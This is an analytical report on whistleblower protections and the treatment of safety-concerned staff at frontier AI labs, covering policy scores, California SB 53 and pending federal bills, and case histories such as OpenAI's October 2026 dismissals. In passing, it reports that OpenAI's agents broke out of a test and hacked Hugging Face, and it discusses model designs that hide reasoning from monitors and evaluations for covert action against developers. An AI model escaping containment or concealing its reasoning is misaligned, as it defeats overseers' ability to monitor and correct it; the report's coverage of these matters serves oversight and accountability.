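The overall score is the average of the five group averages. The institute uses published documents and the companies' answers to its survey, and it gives 0 where it has no information.

| Lab | Late 2025 | Summer 2026 | Main evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy on breaches of its safety framework |
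| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |

The order of the top three means very little. Google told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed since its previous answers, yet its score rose by 0.7, more than twice the gap between first and third place. Its score for letting anonymous reporters exchange messages with investigators fell from 10 to 0, and its score for protecting people who handle reports rose from 0 to 8. The institute also gave Google 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although Google had said it does this.

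OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way communication too, even though the Integrity Line allows it, according to OpenAI's policy. Correcting that score would raise OpenAI's total from 5.4 to 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports quickly and for giving feedback within three months, and those promises apply only to reports of misconduct. For someone with a safety concern, both scores should arguably be 0, which would cut the total to about 4.6.

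Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the survey for the first time. In December 2025, Fortune described Meta as the only one of five American companies that had not responded. Its score for provisions specific to AI safety rose from 0 to 8, even though it was still developing its AI protocol. Much of the improvement may therefore come from Meta telling the institute more about its existing rules. The gap between xAI and the others is more believable, because xAI's own answers described a narrow policy with few guarantees.

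*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Risk culture, the topic most relevant to speaking up, is one of six under governance, where the median was 20%. A company that combined the best governance practices found across the 12 would have scored 75% on governance, so it is possible to write stronger commitments than most companies have.

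Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments in the frameworks and did not judge how good those commitments were. A lab could score poorly if its whistleblowing rules were in another document, or well if its framework included a sentence about encouraging staff to speak up. They also warned that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do.

Neither rating measures whether staff know the rules, believe them or have used them. The Future of Life Institute's criteria include measuring the system's effectiveness and checking on reporters for at least a year after a case closes, but every lab scored 0 on both in late 2025 and again in 2026. A separate part of the index covers how labs have treated people who spoke up, and its model of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A survey result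 like that from each lab would be better evidence of likely reporting than all 29 scores for its policy.

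## What legal force do those promises have?

In the United States, a lab's written promise to protect people who raise concerns has little legal force by itself. Staff depend mostly on statutes, which have long protected reports of lawbreaking better than warnings about a lawful but dangerous model. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, narrowed that gap in January 2026, but its strongest protections cover only some employees and the most extreme dangers.

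### Why a promise may not bind

Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A policy against retaliation usually doesn't change this, and Boles, Eisenstadt and Pacella conclude in *Whistleblowing in the Compliance Era* that such promises are generally unenforceable. They examined discrimination, securities fraud and corruption, where companies often prohibit more than the law does and ask staff to report every breach. The federal statutes against retaliation don't protect reports of conduct that breaches only company policy, so an employee who is fired for making a report the code asks for may have no claim. Many employees can't tell company rules from legal ones, because companies often present their codes as if they were law.

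Many AI safety concerns fall into this gap. OpenAI's policy, for example, invites staff to escalate worries about decisions that break no rule. If no statute covers the report, a dismissed employee might rely on the judge-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that this rule varies widely by state and that even a lawyer may struggle to predict whether it will apply. Some courts also treat a staff handbook as a contract, but employers often add a disclaimer to prevent that.

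Contracts can also weaken protection. A broad nondisclosure agreement can deter someone from reporting even if a court would not enforce it, so the institute wants statutes to make such agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers. In 2024, OpenAI promised to drop its restrictive exit terms after they became public, without a change in the law.

Staff who report safety concerns may also be liable for disclosing trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who shows a regulator confidential test results for a lawful model may not qualify.

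### What California protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees throughout the state, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), an employer may not stop staff from reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a law or regulation. Staff can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The section also prohibits retaliation, and it applies even when reporting is part of the person's job, as it is for a lab's safety testers.

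Section 1102.5 doesn't cover dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that provides extremely effective help in making bioweapons after a little work to get around its safeguards. If the company releases the model anyway and breaks no law, the section does not protect a tester who warns the government.

California's SB 53 would protect that tester. It bars retaliation against a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

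A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

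- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The institute criticised an earlier draft for not covering models that help terrorists build conventional explosives. The final list does not cover them either.

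Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53's other rules. The most important of these requires large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Bommasani and colleagues worried that a lab could release a model without following its own safety protocol. If the protocol is part of the published framework, skipping it now breaks state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it.

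The table shows how the two California laws would apply to three reports to the state's Attorney General, assuming the employee's belief is reasonable and the safety tester is a covered employee.

| Report | Safety tester | Sales engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A large lab skipped a test that its published framework requires | Protected | Protected |
| A lawful launch could help someone make a biological weapon that kills hundreds | Protected | Not protected |
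| A lawful launch could help someone make conventional explosives | Not protected | Not protected |

Protection in the first row depends on what the lab chose to write, as with Anthropic's reporting channel, although SB 53 requires a large lab to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. A lab could strengthen its promises by writing its whistleblowing rules into the framework, which would arguably create a legal duty to follow them. Only the Attorney General could enforce that duty, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it would not directly help a dismissed employee.

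SB 53 makes it easier for covered employees to win a retaliation case. They must show that their report probably contributed to how the lab treated them. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can block the lab's action while the case continues, and must consider whether the action would deter other staff from reporting. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside researcher, because it covers disclosures only to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company.

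### The internal channel and the numbers it produces

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a reasonable way to report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing.

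For covered employees, this is stronger than OpenAI's general process for safety concerns. But a quarter is long enough that directors might first hear in March about a concern an employee raised in January, after the lab had released the model in February.

Labs must also tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or in writing once a year. That should reduce the ignorance AIWI found among lab staff. It could also make some of them more nervous, as vivid promises of protection did in Wainberg and Perreault's experiment with auditing students.

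From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These figures will exclude staff who told only a manager or the company's hotline, and SB 53 does not require labs to publish how many concerns they receive through their own channels. The figures are also unlikely to show which lab each report came from, and individual reports to the state are exempt from public records requests.

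### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These laws should give staff more legal duties to cite when a lab neglects safety.

General whistleblower laws in Illinois and New York already cover some dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI describes an Illinois law that protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that most states protect only reports of legal violations and identify New York as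 an exception. A sales engineer in Chicago who warns about a lawful launch may therefore have better protection than a colleague in the same job in San Francisco.

The EU Whistleblower Directive prohibits retaliation and requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026, it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law rather than warnings about danger in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger could be a breach. Google DeepMind's staff in London come under British law instead, which protects certain disclosures about dangers to health or safety.

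### Federal bills

No federal statute specifically protects people who raise AI safety concerns. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff at listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta, but only if their disclosure involves securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go much further. It would protect reports of any violation of federal law related to AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Unlike SB 53, it would set no minimum number of deaths, and it would cover former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. It would also ban clauses, agreed to before any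 dispute has arisen, that force employees to take disputes to private arbitration. AIWI supports the bill and approves of this ban.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposals in the next Congress.

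Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, could override some state rules. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Whistleblower protection isn't among them, and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill preserves laws that apply generally, which should include section 1102.5. SB 53's protections are less secure because they apply only to AI developers. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

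In November 2026 Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without the Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, whose platform includes AI whistleblower protections, will join the House. Still, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

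The White House has already opposed one state bill with such protections, Utah's HB 286, which would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

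The companies agreed to four controls: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee would receive reports from the teams running the controls and from the auditors. Some safety concerns could therefore reach directors through routine reporting. But none of the four commitments includes a channel for someone who disagrees with their team's report, or protection for that person afterwards.

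The accord gives employees nothing to enforce if their lab ignores it. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own frameworks. A commitment therefore gains some legal force there if a lab copies it from the accord into its framework.

### Does legal protection change reporting?

There is little direct evidence that legal protection makes people report more. The Institute for Law & AI argues that clearer laws would encourage more people to come forward by reducing uncertainty and drawing attention to the issue. The institute offers no data on this, but it is plausible, especially since fear of retaliation seemed to affect real decisions more than imagined ones in Oelrich's survey.

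In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020, *Whistleblower Protection*) compared protection that depended only on what the employee believed with stricter protection that depended on the facts. Belief-based protection led to more reports, both truthful and fraudulent. The fraudulent reports weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate, which made the protection less effective at deterring misconduct. Fact-based protection reduced these problems.

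More reports can lead to fewer discoveries. Suppose a strict standard for protection brings in 10 true reports and 2 false ones, while an easier standard brings in 16 of each. An office with time to investigate 12 reports would find all 10 real problems under the strict standard, but only about six under the easier one if it picked reports at random.

SB 53 is closer to the easier rule, because a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists. The experiment suggests that this will bring in more reports, some of them poor. Critics of such laws fear fraud by weak employees who want protection from dismissal, but a lab's poor reports would more often be honest mistakes about a model. Strict, fact-based protection would also suit AI safety badly, because a tester who warns that a model could help someone make a weapon can't prove it before anyone has tried, and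 a successful warning would prevent the attempt.

Legal protection also often comes late. Wells Fargo fired a branch manager in Pomona in 2011, and the federal order to reinstate the manager did not come until 2017. In those six years, colleagues could have concluded that speaking up would get them fired.

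## What has happened to lab staff who raised safety concerns?

Some lab staff who raised safety concerns have lost their jobs, some had no effect, and a few changed how their company behaves. In the disputed dismissals, the companies cite leaks or misconduct and deny punishing anyone for speaking up. They have rarely published enough evidence for outsiders to judge. Most of the well-documented disputes are at OpenAI.

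### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk equity that AIWI values at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

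Kokotajlo wrote about his decision on LessWrong, an online forum, and Vox reported on the agreements in May. OpenAI then said it was removing some of the more onerous terms, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

It is hard to know how many people the agreements kept quiet. A LessWrong post cited by AIWI says they bound more than 500 former employees for life, with only five publicly confirmed releases. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have taken anyone's equity. Transformer wrote that Kokotajlo had given his up, while AIWI describes it as at risk. The threat could work even if OpenAI would never have carried it out, since someone with most of their savings in OpenAI shares had good reason not to risk them. It also applied to former employees, who are otherwise freer to talk because they no longer have a manager to fear.

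In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former lab workers published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). AIWI names seven publicly known signatories and lists only one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, as a current lab employee. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

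The next month, in the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, senators asked the company to describe its non-retaliation policies and say who its reporting channels reported to. OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy that October.

OpenAI's leaders also released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite staff concerns about the schedule, and sped through safety testing, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). A spokesperson denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. By April 2025, insiders were anonymously telling journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations for later models from months to days. The company had a hotline and a published policy by then, so these insiders had either tried the internal channels without success or chosen not to use them.

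### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He thought the company was doing too little to protect its algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by spies, especially those of the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote a memo about this and shared it with the board after a major security incident.

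Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises a later interview in which Aschenbrenner said that human resources had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, and had given him an official warning for sending the memo to the board. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and a teammate, Pavel Izmailov, reportedly over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said that before his dismissal OpenAI had questioned him at length about his views on safety and the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company.

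He disputes the allegation. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The reports give much less detail about Izmailov.

Aschenbrenner admits sharing a document, so the dispute is about whether it was sensitive and whether his memo counted against him. Both could be true, since a company might have a legitimate complaint about a document and pursue it harder because the employee had annoyed his managers. The warning he describes is the most serious part of his story, because it would mean that OpenAI penalised someone explicitly for reporting a concern to directors. This claim rests on his word, although an official warning should have left a record that could confirm or refute it.

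### Concerns raised before the summer of 2026

As a vice president at OpenAI, Ryan Beiermeister led the team that writes the company's rules for how people may use its products. She opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults use ChatGPT for erotica. According to Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, she told colleagues that it could harm users, that the company could not reliably keep the content from teenagers, and that its safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak.

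OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokeswoman said Beiermeister's departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Several other employees and members of OpenAI's well-being advisory council had also expressed concerns about adult mode. If none of them were punished for it, that would count somewhat in the company's favour, but Mint doesn't report how OpenAI treated the other employees. Nobody has published the evidence behind the discrimination finding. Beiermeister's opposition may have caused her dismissal despite the misconduct finding, but this hasn't been established.

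Around the same period, two other OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives because they were concerned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

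The New York Times saw the e-mails, and DT Next republished its report as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. OpenAI's own account of the hack partly supports the employees. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and that the company acknowledged early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

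The employees stayed anonymous in the press, and the report describes no retaliation against them. A formal escalation might not have changed the outcome, because the executives had already received the warning and preferred to move quickly. But the warning may have looked less convincing at the time than it does in hindsight, and outsiders don't know how many similar e-mails executives receive about dangers that never materialise.

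### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been worried that new model designs would hide more of a model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps as they work, which gives people a chance to spot misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had co-led a 2025 paper on preserving that opportunity, written with Wang, leaders from OpenAI and rival labs, and others. Korbak also thought METR, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, was getting too little access to investigate the July hack. Wang worried mainly that AI development was moving too fast.

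They raised most of these concerns during ordinary work. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Balesni shared a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, in an internal chat channel. About two dozen people could read the channel, including OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation and argued internally for giving it more access. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

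On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak, according to Balesni, and found disappearing messages turned on in some of the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

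All three say that they never shared confidential information outside the company, and that they heard reasons in person but OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
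| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets | OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, and he removed secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported opening the message by mistake |

The researchers published a letter on 8 October to OpenAI's board members and several safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep models' reasoning readable and to continue working with outside evaluators, and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express, they wrote that the rules were still taking shape during the investigation of the July hack and that employees no longer knew what they were allowed to do.

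OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (The Indian Express, 2026). It also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but gave no details. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with the evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A company leader had already told staff in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

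### What remains disputed

OpenAI's explanation is partly plausible. It was investigating what it believed was a real leak, and its policy lists disclosure to third parties and use of unauthorised communication channels as misconduct. It also questioned other people, so investigators may have had grounds for singling out these three. Korbak acknowledges using Signal with Greenblatt, and OpenAI says it had not approved the app. Disappearing messages would worry most leak investigators, even if Korbak is right that people in Silicon Valley use them as a basic security precaution.

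OpenAI has said that Signal was not the only reason but has not publicly given the others. It has also said that Wang's access to the executive's email was not itself the problem, which makes the reason for her dismissal less clear. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. If the messages have disappeared, neither side may be able to prove what they contained.

The fact that all three were outspoken about safety is only weak evidence of retaliation. The investigators were looking for people in contact with an outside safety researcher, and most such people at a lab would be safety researchers with strong views, so we would expect roughly the same pattern whether or not OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out. It would be more informative to compare their treatment with that of staff who used Signal for sensitive work but had never criticised the company.

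Balesni initially called the dismissals a pretext. *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, in The Hans India, reports that he has since said part of him wishes the explanation were a badly executed investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. An overreaction like that would not be retaliation, but it could frighten colleagues just as much. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. His account is second-hand, and he is involved in the dispute.

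Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. A full answer to that question would be unusually useful because it would cover people who never went public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the House Democrats set a deadline of 13 November.

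California sued OpenAI in November, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit concerns the July hack and other incidents, not the dismissals, but it could reveal more internal messages about how executives responded to staff warnings.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to retreat from this. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four outside organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

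- Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind (reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

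The agreements show that OpenAI did not abandon outside evaluation, but they give evaluators much less access than employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal chat. It quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but noted that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

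The terms between OpenAI and Apollo limit how OpenAI employees can raise safety concerns with Apollo's evaluators. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the evaluators can speak with. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

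These rules have reasons behind them, since an evaluator who published every complaint would spread errors and perhaps secrets. Written procedures could also protect staff from the uncertainty that Korbak says he faced. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people. If the company refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of disclosure essential to the agreement.

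But the arrangement is a poor channel for frightened employees, because the company would learn of the contact before they had explained their concerns. Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is going on. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the broader criticism that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms.

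Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, is more generous. Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has told its own staff to share information with them. The arrangement excludes some categories of information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. An Anthropic researcher worried about a design that hides a model's reasoning, as Balesni was at OpenAI, might therefore be unable to explain the problem to METR in any detail.

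### Google and Anthropic

At Google, Timnit Gebru raised concerns about the risks of AI in a 2020 research paper. Her manager approved the paper, but executives blocked its publication, and she left soon afterwards. Gebru says Google dismissed her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. More than 7,000 people signed an open letter in protest, members of Congress sent the company questions, and Google reorganised its work on AI ethics, according to AIWI. The protest therefore had an effect, but Gebru did not get her job back.

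Another Google researcher, Jack Poulson, spent about a month in 2018 asking internally about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. He then resigned and criticised the project in public, and Google eventually ended it. AIWI credits him with contributing to that decision, but many others also opposed Dragonfly, so it is uncertain how much he influenced it.

The Future of Life Institute describes repeated conflicts at Google between managers and staff who raised ethical or scientific objections, and says the company often treated these conflicts as security or academic disputes. Its most recent example, from late 2025, is a lawsuit by a former Google Cloud director who says he suffered retaliation after reporting that a supervisor was drunk at work. Because that complaint was about misconduct, it is little evidence of how Google DeepMind handles a disputed launch. Nanda's case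 is more relevant because he signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name and AIWI still lists him as a Google DeepMind employee.

The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 review recorded no publicly reported case of retaliation at Anthropic since the summer. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, two months after OpenAI's terms caused a scandal. No named employee had to risk a large sum to bring about Anthropic's change, though the timing suggests that pressure on OpenAI helped.

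In January 2026, Anthropic engineers raised concerns internally about a Pentagon request that the company drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They objected to a customer's demand rather than to a decision by Anthropic, so the episode is a weak test of how the company treats internal critics. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over AI risk in the summer of 2026, and his public warning helped persuade industry leaders to discuss slowing down.

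### Meta and xAI

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a book critical of the company. Meta obtained an order that prevents her from disparaging it, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach, according to Louise Haigh, a British member of Parliament. Haigh accused Meta of trying to "silence and punish" Wynn-Williams. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. Her case was about the company's general conduct rather than AI safety, but it would be relevant to an AI researcher at Meta with a similar agreement.

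Frances Haugen, who also worked at Facebook, had more effect on the law. She released internal documents indicating that the company knew its products caused harm, and her testimony influenced online safety laws in Britain and the European Union.

In August 2025 a leaked internal document showed that Meta had permitted its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy or engineering staff could in theory have objected internally, but they would have had to persuade the company lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist who had already approved the rules. After the leak, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation.

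More than 30 current and former xAI data labellers, most of them speaking anonymously, told journalists in September 2025 that the company's chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material in response to users' requests. AIWI reports that xAI's safety team had raised concerns internally about staff exposure to such material and that the company did not act on them. AIWI did not ask the companies in its cases for comment, so its account lacks xAI's side.

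Two months earlier, xAI staff had leaked documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to film their faces to help train Grok. Some were uneasy about giving the company perpetual rights to the recordings. The Future of Life Institute had found no public response from xAI by late 2025. The staff who objected stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they suffered for it.

Anonymity can also be hard to keep. In February 2026, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could compare news stories containing leaks with internal messages, e-mails and documents to identify who had access to the leaked information. The tool was for finding leakers, not hotline users, but an employee who had done both might not trust the company to keep leak investigations separate from hotline reports.

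### Concerns that companies acted on

A few people have raised a concern in public and kept their jobs. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, warned internally that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, then reported it to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features. Jones appears to have stayed at the company. Microsoft is not usually counted among the frontier labs, but the image generator ran on OpenAI's technology.

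The campaign to slow AI development is a larger example. Wang helped popularise the term "pacing" for it, and more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a slowdown. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later endorsed the idea. This shows that staff can influence their leaders without using a whistleblowing channel, though the July hack and Coxon's resignation also put pressure on the executives.

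A signatory's dismissal may be unrelated to signing. If the companies dismissed 4% of their staff each year for other reasons, about ten of 1,000 signatories would lose their jobs within three months. As at Wells Fargo, only a comparison with similar staff could reveal retaliation.

### What the record leaves out

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six about named people and 16 about anonymous ones. All six named people tried internal channels first, and AIWI found some change at the company in every case. Neither finding applies to staff in general, because people whose concerns had no effect are less likely to become well known, and people whose managers fixed the problem had no reason to go public.

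OpenAI says that "spirited and highly critical" debates about safety happen there every day. That may well be true, and the public record of disputes can neither refute it nor show how often retaliation happens. Suppose staff at one lab raise 400 concerns a year, while staff at another raise only 40 because they are frightened, and managers at each lab punish four of the people who raised them. The retaliation rate would be 1% at the first lab and 10% at the second, but if all eight people went to the press, the two labs would look equally bad.

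A lack of reported cases does not show that staff can raise concerns safely. The Future of Life Institute found no reports of retaliation or of disputed confidentiality agreements at the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Z.ai, but staff there may have less access to journalists or more to fear from talking to them. Its late-2025 review found no new cases at OpenAI since the summer, but the company dismissed Beiermeister weeks later.

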